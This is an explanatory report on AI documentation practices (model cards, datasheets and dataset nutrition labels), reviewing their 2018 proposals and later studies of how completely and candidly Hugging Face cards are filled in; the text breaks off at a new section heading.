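# Model cards, datasheets and nutrition labels for AI: how well they are filled in, and what that predicts for descriptions of AI agents' actions

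## What are model cards, datasheets and AI nutrition labels?

A model card is a short structured document in which the maker of an AI model describes what the model is for, how they trained and tested it, and where it falls short. A datasheet describes a dataset through written answers to standard questions about how its makers gathered the data and what others should use it for. An AI nutrition label is a one-page summary of a dataset or AI product, laid out like the nutrition panel on packaged food. Researchers proposed all three between March and October 2018, and the ideas caught on, at least among other researchers. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations each for datasheets and model cards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still advises organisations not to add a training dataset to their registers unless it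 has a datasheet.

Google's *Face Detection* card is an example of a model card. It describes a model that takes a photo or video and returns a box around each face, along with the positions of the main facial landmarks. Google states that the model "does not attempt to discover identities or demographics", and reports how well it works on different kinds of images and faces. A developer can see from this that the model might be suitable for counting the people in a queue, but not for recognising returning customers. Developers who use the card are relying on Google, which built the model, chose the tests and wrote the card.

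### The problem in 2018

People who build AI products often start from a dataset or model that somebody else made, and they may use it in ways its maker never considered. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) complained in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that the documentation for trained models, where any existed, contained very little about performance, intended uses or likely pitfalls. Systematic errors were discovered only after release, when the people affected reported them. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and then worked with other researchers to measure the problem.

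*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding from that work that three commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women. Gebru and colleagues blame much of this on data. They argue that a bias in a dataset spreads through every system built on it, "much like a faulty capacitor in a circuit", and that the risk grows when the developer using the dataset lacks expertise in machine learning or in the field where it is applied.

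Few organisations had a routine for catching such problems early. For *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) surveyed people who work with data. 47% reported doing some analysis of a dataset before building a model on it, and 74% said their organisation had no explicit best practices for such analysis. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that the survey was small and leaned towards the American and European private sector, so the figures are rough.

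### Datasheets: the electronics analogy

Electronics manufacturers have long supplied a datasheet with every component, however simple, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They do this because a capacitor that works well in one circuit can cause trouble in another where small departures from ideal behaviour matter. Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet too.

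Their version has over fifty questions, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The questions are in seven groups that follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (which includes cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. Some are simple factual questions, such as who paid for the work and how many items the dataset contains. Others are less comfortable to answer. The creators must explain in the composition group whether anyone could identify individuals from the data. In the collection group, they must give the pay of any crowdworkers and explain whether the people in the data consented and could later change their minds. The uses group includes the question "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?"

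Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer each group at the relevant stage. They worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers. They also opposed automating the process, because the form is meant to make creators think, and creators can skip that thinking if a program fills it in.

Gebru and colleagues revised the questions for about a year, partly by testing them with product teams at two large American technology companies. An early version had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations. Product teams tended to avoid answering it, so the researchers moved its questions into the other sections. After advice from outside lawyers, they also replaced questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones meant to bring out the same information without requiring a legal judgement. They give no numbers, but their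 account is early evidence that teams skip awkward questions when these are grouped in their own section, and that layout makes some difference.

### Nutrition labels: the food analogy

Holland and colleagues modeled their dataset label on the standard "Nutrition Facts" panel, which a 1990 US law made compulsory on many foods. In surveys they cite, more than 80% of consumers said they looked at the panel when deciding what to buy or eat, and five years after the law, about a third had stopped buying some food because of what they read there. With a similar label for datasets, a data specialist could compare several quickly and discard a bad one before spending months on it.

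The dataset label has seven modules, of which only Metadata is compulsory. It lists basics such as file format, size, licence and the percentage of missing cells. Provenance records where the data came from and whom to contact, and Variables explains each column. A person has to write most of this, but software can generate the Statistics module and the Pair Plots, which chart any two columns against each other. The two more ambitious modules are Probabilistic Model, which generates synthetic data to estimate patterns for cases with few examples, and Ground Truth Correlations, which compares the dataset with an outside reference such as the census.

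Holland and colleagues built a prototype label for Dollars for Docs, a database of payments from drug and medical device companies to American doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. They compared the payments with the 2010 census, and the label showed a slight positive correlation between payments and the white share of a zip code's population, and a slight negative one for rural areas. The payments data did not include race, but a model trained on it could still have picked up a racial pattern, and the label gives its user a reason to check for one before training.

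Holland and colleagues wanted software to fill in as many of the label's fields as possible and alert a person to the rest. The datasheet takes the opposite approach to automation. Both approaches are reasonable given what each form contains, because a program can count missing cells but cannot determine why somebody collected the data or whether the people in it agreed.

Some software companies have since used the layout for "AI nutrition facts" labels on their products, written more for customers than for data specialists.

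### Model cards and the smile detector

Mitchell and colleagues wanted a one- or two-page record of the finished model rather than the data. The system cards that large AI companies now publish with new models are much longer reports on safety and capabilities. Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections and filled in two sample cards, one for a model that decides whether a face in a photograph is smiling. That model's training and test images come from CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs.

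| Section | What the maker writes there | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1; a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Uses and users in mind; uses out of scope | Cartoon smiles, help for blind people, finding smiling photos; not for detecting emotion |
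| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Tested by gender and age; race, skin type, camera and lighting relevant but untested |
| Metrics | Measures of error, and the reason for choosing them | Four error rates, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, and why these | CelebA test images, chosen as a "basic proof-of-concept" |
| Training data | The same detail as for evaluation data, where possible | CelebA training images |
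| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Charts of the error rates by gender and age |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, harms, steps taken against them | The faces are celebrities'; the model infers no new information |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and gaps in the testing | No labels for race or skin type; only two gender categories |

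The quantitative analyses are the most important part of a model card. Mitchell and colleagues insist on disaggregated results, with a separate figure for each group of people. For the smile detector, they report four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of faces labelled "smiling" that were not smiling, and the false omission rate is the share of faces labelled "not smiling" that were.

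At the cut-off that Mitchell and colleagues chose, the four overall rates all lie between 0.04 and 0.14. The breakdown by group shows weaknesses that a reader could miss from those figures alone. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for the other groups, which means that when the model labels an older man as smiling, it is more often wrong. The false negative rate is also higher for men as a whole, so the model misses a larger share of their real smiles.

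An average can hide this, as an invented example shows. Suppose older men make up a tenth of the faces that a model labels as smiling, and the label is wrong for 14% of them, compared with 4% of everyone else given that label. The overall false discovery rate is then 0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 4% = 5%. That figure alone makes the model look uniformly good, even though the rate for older men is more than three times the rate for everyone else.

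Splitting the results by one characteristic at a time may not be enough either. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed discrimination lawsuit against General Motors in 1976. The judges noted that the company hired both women and Black people. They overlooked that the women were white and worked as secretaries, while the Black employees were men and worked in the factories, which left Black women with no chance of a job. For the same reason, a model card with figures for men and for older people should also have one for older men.

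Based on this breakdown, Mitchell and colleagues thought the smile detector would suit an app that picks out "fun moments" from an album, where finding smiles matters more than ruling them out. They advised caution about using it on a diverse audience and suggested training it further on pictures of older men.

The main weakness of their card, which the card discloses, is that it has no results by race or skin type, the factors behind Buolamwini's findings. No public dataset of smiles had the necessary labels. The ethical considerations section is also weak, at only two short sentences. It groups the ethical questions in one place, an arrangement that Gebru and colleagues abandoned because product teams avoided it.

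The other sample card describes a program that scores online comments for toxicity, and shows how an updated card can record changes between versions. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but version 5 performed much more evenly. The training data was proprietary, so the card only outlines it. Mitchell and colleagues accept that full details of training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and ask for a minimum instead. A company that wants to protect its data could therefore leave out much of that section and still follow the template.

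### How the forms were supposed to help, and who checks them

The authors expected these documents to help in two ways. The first is by making the people who build a dataset or model reflect on their work. Someone who has to write down how they collected their data, or how their model performs on older men, may notice a problem in time to fix it. In principle, this works even if nobody ever reads the document. Gebru and colleagues name this reflection as the main purpose for dataset creators, and *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) likewise describes the model card as a way to encourage responsible practice during development.

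Mitchell and colleagues also argued that if cards become standard, people can compare models and choose the one that suits their purpose, which gives makers a reason to supply good information. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM, made the commercial version of this argument. It proposed a similar document for complete AI services, which may combine several models. Customers cannot easily tell a good service from a bad one, so bad services can drive out good ones. Suppliers who disclose more should win trust and business.

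The two routes have different requirements. Reflection requires a person to write the card while there is still time to change something, so a card that software generates after the work is over doesn't prompt any reflection. For choice, either a person or software can write the card, as long as the information is included, is true and reaches someone who can act on it.

In either case the maker normally fills in the form, and nobody has to check it. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones. They also recommended outside audits. Gebru and colleagues stated that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. Holland and colleagues left open who should write a label, and suggested that the label might have to disclose the writer's relationship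 to the dataset.

Arnold and colleagues examined the problem of self-reporting most closely, because they modeled FactSheets on an existing kind of self-certification, the supplier's declaration of conformity. In such a declaration, a company assures customers in writing that its product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. They warned that suppliers "may choose conditions which present the service in a favorable light", and wanted precise common tests that customers could repeat. They also wanted FactSheets to be permanent records, so that suppliers could add results but never remove them. They still proposed keeping FactSheets voluntary at first, because they feared stifling a young industry. They expected independent certification to follow only where the stakes were highest, as with children's products in the United States, which an approved laboratory must test.

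The analogies with food and electronics are weaker here, because the 2018 proposals borrowed the layout of those labels without the standards or law behind them. International standards specify how to test a capacitor for its datasheet, and an act of Congress requires the nutrition panel on a cereal box.

### How Hugging Face made the card a default

Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing AI models and datasets, did much to bring model cards from research papers into everyday use. Each model on the site has a repository, a folder of files with a history of changes. The model card is the repository's README.md file, which the site displays as the model's page. Datasets have an equivalent called the dataset card. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a model card starts with a block of metadata, with fields such as language, licence and training datasets, followed by ordinary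 text.

The site uses the metadata to let visitors filter models by task, licence or dataset, so a model without a licence field is left out of some searches. Limitations belong in the text, so omitting them does not remove a model from these searches.

In 2022 Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Margaret Mitchell, the original proposal's lead author, published Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*. The guidebook came with an updated template, instructions for completing it, and a tool for writing cards without programming. The template keeps most of the 2018 content under new headings, such as "Uses" and "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". It adds environmental impact and an optional assessment of social harms, with questions such as whether the model is safe for children.

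Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the writing among three roles. A developer supplies the technical details, a project organiser describes the model and its uses, and a "sociotechnic" writes the parts on bias and risks. The sociotechnic, for instance a lawyer or an ethicist, should be able to analyse how technology and society affect each other over the long term. One person may fill several roles, and a student working alone has to fill all three.

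The same instructions recommend breaking test results down by group, but state that makers most often use the section to report overall scores on standard benchmarks. Makers on the site therefore usually leave out the kind of result that revealed the smile detector's trouble with older men.

Hugging Face recommends model cards, but *Building a model card*, part of its online course, says that they "are not a requirement" and that students may leave sections out. The company has made cards easy to create. A button on its upload site fills the README file with a template full of placeholders. According to Hugging Face's *Sharing* guide, its training software can upload a finished model and automatically add the training settings and results to the card. One such card, uploaded in January 2026, still contained the software's note that the maker "should probably proofread and complete it".

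Other automatically generated cards contain almost nothing. One on Hugging Face, titled "Model Card for Model ID", has "[More Information Needed]" in place of the developer, the licence, the intended uses, the training data, the test results, and the model's biases, risks and limitations. Under "Recommendations", the software inserted a statement that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model", although the card lists none.

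### Presence, completeness, candour and use

Whether a model like that "has a model card" depends on what one is counting, and studies of these documents count different things.

The simplest measure is presence, which is whether the document exists, so a blank card counts. A site can raise presence a great deal by changing its software, even if no maker writes anything.

Completeness is how much of the form is filled in. Researchers can measure it as a fill rate, the share of documents in which a given section or field has any content. The blank card would score close to zero, but perhaps not exactly zero, because a careless count would include the stock sentence under "Recommendations" as an answer.

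Candour is how specifically and truthfully a filled-in section states unfavourable facts. The stock sentence has none because it is boilerplate, meaning general wording that could go unchanged into almost any model's card. The smile detector's entry on race and skin type is candid because it names a particular gap that a buyer might well mind. Measuring candour takes a lot of work. A reader can tell from the card whether an entry is specific, but someone has to examine the model to find out whether the entry is true or whether the maker left out something worse.

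Use means that somebody reads the document and acts differently as a result, for example by choosing another model. The second of the two routes depends entirely on use. Use leaves few traces on a public website, so researchers have looked at substitutes such as downloads. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that cards had a "moderate effect" on downloads. A download does not show that anyone read the card, so experiments that give readers cards and observe what they do provide better evidence.

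## How many models and datasets have a card, and which parts are filled in?

Almost every popular model now has a card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, even if its training data and code stay private. Of the 500, 99.6% had a card of some kind, 85.0% stated a licence and 75.2% had what Chae and colleagues call "safety-specific fields". Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists what people may not do with the model, such as break the law or deceive others.

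The last figure depends on how Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, are treated. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. Counting it would nearly double the figure, to about 40%. Excluding it is reasonable, since somebody could easily download a Qwen model without learning that the policy exists.

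The 75.2% is harder to interpret because Chae and colleagues do not define "safety-specific fields", and the method they describe is a search for safety-related words. A card can contain such words but no information about safety.

### How many have a card at all

The 500 most-downloaded models are a tiny part of Hugging Face, which hosted nearly three million public models by mid-2026. *What's documented in AI?* is the earliest large count of the whole site and covers all 74,970 models that were public on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) had a card. (The paper's text gives 44.2%, which is an arithmetic error.) The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

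*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) repeated the count on 1.86 million models and found cards for 67.0% of them. Researchers have since collected records for larger sets of models but analysed the documentation of only the more popular ones.

In *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, Schölzel (2024) looked only at models with at least three "likes", using data up to September 2023. Just under 90% of these had a card. Schölzel left out one user who had uploaded a very large number of compressed copies of language models. A single prolific account can noticeably shift a count that weights every upload equally.

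*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Of these, 58.2% had a card file, but nearly half of the files were empty, so only 30.9% of datasets had a card with any text. As with models, the documented datasets drew nearly all the downloads (95.0%), and 82 datasets accounted for 80% of all downloads.

| Date of data | What the researchers counted | Share with a card | Source |
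|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | All 74,970 models | 42.8% | *What's documented in AI?* |
| March 2023 | All 24,065 datasets | 58.2% (30.9% with any text) | Yang and colleagues |
| September 2023 | Models with at least three likes | Just under 90% | Schölzel |
| Published August 2025 | All 1.86 million models | 67.0% | Laufer and colleagues |
| January 2026 | The 500 most-downloaded open-weight models | 99.6% | Chae and colleagues |

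The figures in the table differ mostly because the researchers included different models. Counting every upload measures how often makers write cards, while a count of popular models is closer to what a typical user will see. Only the two counts of all models can be compared directly over time, and they show the share of models with a card rising from 42.8% to 67.0% in about three years.

Automatically generated cards may account for some of that rise. Laufer and colleagues traced "family trees" of models, in which developers adapt an existing model and upload the result as a new one. Cards tended to get shorter from parent to child and to rely more on templates and automatically generated text. These families can be large (one IBM model had 146 descendants), so one well-documented model can lead to many thinly documented ones.

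The median card in their data was about 238 words long. The shortest had 11 characters, and the longest had about 2.8 million words.

### Which sections makers fill in

*What's documented in AI?* also gives fill rates for individual sections, as shares of the 32,111 cards, so models without a card are not counted. The last column gives the average weekly change, after allowing for differences between types of model.

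| Section | All cards | 100 most-downloaded | Weekly change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% | +0.23 |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% | −0.28 |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% | −0.08 |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% | −0.17 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% | +0.02 |

Makers described how they trained a model far more often than how well it worked or where it failed. Of the models on the site, 42.8% had a card, and 17.4% of those cards had a section on limitations, so only about 7% of all the models had such a section. Even fewer had a section on environmental impact, and software had written most of those sections.

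Among the 1,000 most-downloaded cards, the limitations sections that makers did fill in averaged 151 words, close to the 168 words for training sections.

The rate for limitations fell by 0.28 percentage points a week, or about 15 points a year, which could not have continued for long from a level of 17.4%. New uploads probably caused the fall. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so recent uploads quickly outnumbered older ones, and if their makers wrote less about limitations, the overall rate would fall even if nobody edited the older cards. Schölzel looked at the history of a few cards and found that their text changed little after the maker first finished it, which fits this explanation.

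However, among models with at least three likes, Schölzel found that the share of cards with a heading about risk, bias, limitations, safety or ethics rose from 10% to between 15% and 20% over three years. Both trends could be real, since cards for models with some likes may have improved while cards for new uploads as a whole got worse. The periods also differ. Schölzel's data continues for almost a year after October 2022, and Hugging Face released its new template in that time. Some of the rise may therefore come from cards that include the template's risk heading with nothing useful under it.

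People who read the cards themselves can avoid this problem. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) used data from August 2024 to study the 500 most-downloaded of 1,207 sentiment analysis models, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. Four people each checked every card against 39 fields of the Hugging Face template and marked each field as having full information, partial information or none. Even though "partial" included information that appeared elsewhere on the card or in a linked paper, 96% of the cards had nothing on bias, risks and limitations.

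More than half of the cards also lacked key details about training, the section that appears to be filled in most often in the 2022 figures. A card that mentions training may still not name the data or describe the procedure. Training datasets were disclosed for only around 15% of the 500 models in the study.

Sentiment models are a narrow group, and many are small projects. In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) studied 123,013 model cards and 6,481 dataset cards that link to a scientific paper, which should be better filled in. They collected the cards in August 2025 and used a language model to sort each card's text into standard fields. They scored each field from 0 (missing) to 1, based on the language model's confidence in what it had extracted. In the model cards, the fields for safety, ethics and performance metrics added almost nothing to the total score. Dataset cards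 were more complete overall, mostly because of their technical fields, but their sections on privacy, legal questions and limitations were also thin.

The most recent large study has a similar result. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to try to assemble an "AI bill of materials" for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. This is a machine-readable list of what went into a model and what a user should know about it. The required fields were complete for every model, but they cover little beyond identifying the model. The fields for limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were weak or missing. Some of these gaps may exist because the software missed information that was in an unexpected place on the card.

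Dataset cards have a section called "Considerations for Using the Data", which covers social impact, biases and other limitations. Yang and colleagues found that it made up only 2.1% of the text in the cards of the 100 most-downloaded datasets. The two largest sections, on what the dataset is and how it is structured, made up 36.2% and 33.6%. Most of the 100 cards did contain the section, since 86.0% had all five recommended sections. The paper must therefore be wrong where it describes 2.1% as the share of cards that contain the section.

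Yang and colleagues also asked five people to rate 150 randomly chosen dataset cards on seven aspects, each out of 5. The description of the dataset scored highest, at 2.92, and guidance on how to use the data scored lowest, at 1.14.

### Why one sample has much higher rates

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) seems to contradict all of this. Of the 100 Hugging Face model cards in the study, more than 90% included evaluation metrics, about 65% covered safety evaluation, about 60% covered bias and fairness, and about 60% listed out-of-scope uses. Only interpretability, meaning information about how the model reaches its outputs, was rare, at about 20%.

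The choice of cards probably explains part of the difference. Mamirov and colleagues say the 100 cards span "diverse model types, parameter scales, and deployment contexts", but they don't say how they picked them. Researchers who want a varied set are likely to choose models they have heard of, and well-known models tend to have fuller cards. The 100 cards may therefore not be representative of Hugging Face, even if Hugging Face is representative of AI documentation in general, as Mamirov and colleagues argue in defense of their approach.

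Popularity alone cannot explain the difference between the two studies. In the 2022 data, only 47% of the 100 most-downloaded cards had an evaluation section, about half the rate in the newer sample. Makers may have written more complete cards in the three years between the studies, but the researchers also used different definitions. Mamirov and colleagues rated each topic as "detailed", "mentioned only" or "absent", and counted it as present even if the card made only a superficial statement about it. They found that cards often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth.

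The older study may also have missed some evaluation results. Its software removed tables, code and links before looking for sections, and model makers may well put test scores in tables.

These figures are therefore compatible with the lower ones. If 65% of the cards in a sample mention safety evaluation but far fewer describe it in detail, a researcher can get a high or a low rate from the same cards, depending on whether any mention counts or only a detailed description.

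### What a keyword search can and cannot show

A million cards are too many to read, so most large studies search them for particular words. This is difficult because makers use different headings. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in 100 cards. Information about how to use the model appeared under 97 of them, and licence information under eight.

Researchers have used different methods to decide whether a section is filled in, and each leads to different errors. Yang and colleagues looked for the exact section titles in Hugging Face's recommended structure, then checked whether there was any text underneath. This avoids counting empty sections, but it misses limitations discussed under a different heading. *What's documented in AI?* describes a more flexible search for keywords in both the headings and the text. For example, a mention of CO2 marked a section as being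 about environmental impact. The software assigned 89.51% of sections to a category. The paper treats this as evidence that the method is reliable, but the figure doesn't measure how many sections were categorized correctly. Someone would have to check a sample by hand to find that out.

Chae and colleagues used a much looser word list. They based it on a guide to the risks of generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and sorted the words, many of them everyday ones, into 12 categories. "Capabilities" counts towards the category on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a card that mentions a model's "multilingual capabilities" would count as addressing weapons risks. "Ecosystem" counts towards environmental impacts, and "availability" towards information security.

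This probably inflated the results. The two most common categories were information security (288 of the 500 models) and weapons (256), and both lists include "capabilities". The third was harmful bias (183 models, or about 37%). Its list is more specific, although "bias" is also the name of a kind of parameter in a neural network.

A word search can badly overstate how much of a card is filled in. Schölzel's analysis would count the blank "Model Card for Model ID" as having a risk section, because its headings include the words "bias", "risks" and "limitations". Kadasi and colleagues' human readers would have marked the same section as having no information.

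A keyword search is more reliable when it finds nothing, because a card with none of the usual words for a model's weaknesses very likely doesn't discuss them, unless it is in another language. The low fill rates are therefore better evidence than the high ones, and it is safest to read the 75.2% as an upper limit on the share of popular cards with safety content. Keyword searches are also useful for comparing groups of cards under the same rule, as long as the template doesn't change in the meantime. A person has to read the cards to judge how candid they are, which is the method *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* used.

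### Are popular models better documented?

Most studies have found that more popular models and datasets have more complete cards. In the 2022 data, the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards, and were more than twice as likely to have a section on limitations. The gap for datasets was larger. Yang and colleagues found all five recommended sections in 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most-downloaded datasets, but in only 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Kadasi and colleagues found that better-documented sentiment models were more popular.

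Zhang and colleagues measured the rank correlation between popularity and card completeness. It is 1 if ranking models by popularity gives the same order as ranking them by completeness, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. For model cards, completeness had a correlation of 0.285 with downloads and 0.408 with likes.

Chae and colleagues disagree, concluding that downloads provide "no predictive signal" for how complete a card's governance documentation is. They compared each model's downloads with the number of governance-related keywords on its card, and found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² below 0.01).

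One reason for the disagreement is that the top 500 sample includes only very popular models, nearly all of which have a card. It therefore leaves out the biggest difference, which is between models that people use and models that nobody uses. A relationship that is clear across the whole site can easily disappear in such a narrow sample.

Kadasi and colleagues also studied a "top 500", but their sample included both popular and obscure models. The first 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads among all the sentiment models they identified, and the other 400 had hardly any users.

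The narrow range is probably not the full explanation. In the 2022 data, 39% of the 100 most-downloaded cards had a limitations section, compared with 22.1% of the top 1,000, which implies a rate of only about 20% for the other 900. So at least in 2022, the rate differed clearly even among quite popular models.

The other likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues scored whether a card had content in each field, while Chae and colleagues counted keywords. A card can contain many keywords because it discusses one risk at length, or describes a model's "capabilities", even if most of the template is blank. A card that answers every question briefly may contain only a few. A weak correlation between downloads and keywords therefore shows little about whether popular models have more complete cards.

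Chae and colleagues found that Meta's and Google's cards tended to have many safety keywords, while Qwen's had few. Since Qwen models made up almost a fifth of the top 500, their brief cards could hide a relationship between downloads and safety content among other developers' models. Among very popular models, the developer is probably a better guide to a card's safety content than the number of downloads.

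A larger study, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that popular models have better cards, though the difference is modest. It started with 2.67 million models from February 2026 and removed recent uploads, very small models and any with fewer than two likes, which left 66,909. The median card had 451 words among the most-downloaded 10% of these and 234 among the bottom 80%.

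This is a small effect by the standard scale that Wu and colleagues used. A randomly chosen popular model has a longer card than a randomly chosen unpopular one about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no relationship. Zhang and colleagues' correlation with downloads, 0.285, is similarly modest. Squaring it shows that the two rankings share around 8% of their variation.

Wu and colleagues also trained a program to tell popular models from unpopular ones using 26 features, and card length was the most useful feature. Cards for popular models had more code examples and more links to papers and software, which help people run or cite a model. They did not measure whether cards had a section on limitations. They checked 18 cards for popular models and found something about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them, but did not do the same check for unpopular models.

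None of these comparisons shows that a good card makes a model popular. Popularity could instead lead to better cards, as Schölzel points out, because a maker with many users has more reason to answer their questions. A large company may also have both a famous name and staff to write documentation. Schölzel ruled out such fixed differences between makers by comparing each model with itself over time, and found that models had about 20 more likes when their card had a risk section than when it did not. But a model could still have gained its users first and its risk section afterwards.

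## Is what the cards say specific and true?

A maker can fill in every section of a card and still leave the reader badly informed if the wording is too vague to act on or a statement is wrong. "This model may contain biases", for example, is too vague to help anyone choose between two models. A statement can also be specific but wrong, as when a card lists the wrong licence.

Researchers can check whether a card is specific by looking for a particular number, group, test or failure. To check whether it is accurate, they need outside evidence, such as the model itself, its files or the licences of its training data. Vague statements are also hard to prove wrong. Almost every model could be said to "contain biases", but if a maker reports a 4% error rate on a named dataset, others can test that figure.

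### A hand count of 132 documents

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) carried out one of the most careful studies of wording, *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. They read 132 documents as they stood in about 2022. Fifty were Hugging Face cards for models with more than 5,000 downloads a month, 24 were model cards on the code-sharing site GitHub, and 28 came from companies. The other 30, included for comparison, were GitHub documents that did not claim to be model cards.

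The researchers first tried to judge quality, such as how accurately and clearly a card described the model's scope, but their raters disagreed too often. They switched to 22 yes/no questions about whether a document contained a given kind of information, such as an explanation of when to use the model. The new ratings were more consistent but no longer measured whether the information was thorough or correct.

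Even the yes/no questions needed several rounds of work. Six people tried the first version on the same ten documents, and the researchers then rewrote the questions that had caused confusion. On 15 more cards, the raters reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.59. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each answer "yes" half the time, they will agree on half the questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.59 would mean they agreed on about 80%. The researchers then clarified the three questions with the most disagreement, which concerned the training data and the kinds of input the model is meant for. Kappa for those three was 0.73 on another 15 cards. The final figures come from one researcher, who rated all 132 documents alone using the tested questions.

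Of the 22 kinds of information, 18 appeared in fewer than half of the documents. The four exceptions were the type of model, its date or version, its intended uses, and some description of the inputs it is meant for. Out-of-scope uses were named in 32% of the documents. Ethics or bias was discussed in 35%, but fewer than 10% described steps taken to deal with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% gave any measurement to support what they said about ethics.

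Companies' cards came top on 11 of the 22 questions and GitHub model cards on eight. Hugging Face cards did worse on most questions, and only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias. On average, the Hugging Face cards contained about as much information as the GitHub documents that never mentioned model cards. Calling a README file a "model card" therefore seems to have had little effect on what makers wrote in it, at least before Hugging Face released its fuller template.

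### Vague answers and precise ones

These counts are generous because they record a vague answer as a "yes", just like a precise one. For the question about inputs, Bhat and colleagues give the example of a Hugging Face card that describes its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a widely used language model from Google). A reader can infer that the model handles Dutch, but not whether it suits news, product reviews or social media, or whether it handles spoken as well as written language.

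Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in pictures, is much more specific. It gives the expected image size, 960 by 544 pixels, and lists conditions in which the model may fail, including objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden or cut off, and dark lighting. A shop owner with a dim camera above a crowded entrance would know from this to test the model before relying on it.

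The answers on ethics varied in the same way. On one card, Salesforce wrote that it had "attempted to avoid bias" by leaving demographic data out of the model. It did not explain which data it meant, whether its collection of the rest could introduce bias, or whether anyone had checked the results. Leaving out a sensitive field often doesn't prevent bias, because other data can stand in for it, as in Dollars for Docs. But Salesforce also wrote one of the better ethics sections in the study, for its text generator CTRL. There it named an outside reviewer, the Partnership on AI, and described what it had done to limit misuse.

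A scale with more than two levels, like the one Mamirov and colleagues used, can capture some of this difference. Bhat and colleagues had trouble early on with judgements of quality, which suggests that raters will agree less often on such a scale. A study that uses one should therefore publish its agreement figures.

### What makers write about limitations

*What's documented in AI?* used software to split the limitations sections on Hugging Face in October 2022 into sentences and group those with similar meanings. The researchers then merged overlapping groups by hand and named the themes. The table gives the share of filled-in limitations sections with at least one sentence on each theme.

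| Theme | All cards | 100 most-downloaded | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of the data | 30.1% | 51.4% | The training text is mostly biomedical, so the model may do worse on other subjects |
| Limits of the model | 27.2% | 54.0% | A summary may leave out the end of a long text |
| Disclaimers | 11.6% | 89.2% | The model is for demonstration only |

The three shares in the first column add up to 68.9%, so at least 31% of the sections contained none of these themes. Some of those sections may have had useful sentences that the software could not assign to a theme. The figures for the most-downloaded models are rough because they come from fewer than 40 sections.

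Among popular models, disclaimers were much more common than statements about what the model or its data lacked. Some disclaimers are useful. For example, a warning that a medical model is not a diagnostic tool rules out a dangerous use. Others mostly assign blame, such as a notice that companies deploying the model are responsible for reducing its risks. The researchers suggest that disclaimers are common on Hugging Face because anyone can download a model there and use it.

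The themes do not separate specific statements from boilerplate. A warning that internet text "may contain all sorts of biases" counts as a limit of the data, and so does the more helpful warning about biomedical text. The share of sections with a specific statement about data is therefore probably lower than 30.1%. Chae and colleagues found the same problem in more recent cards, where safety sections often warn of harmful content without naming a test or an observed failure.

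### Do models perform as well as their cards state?

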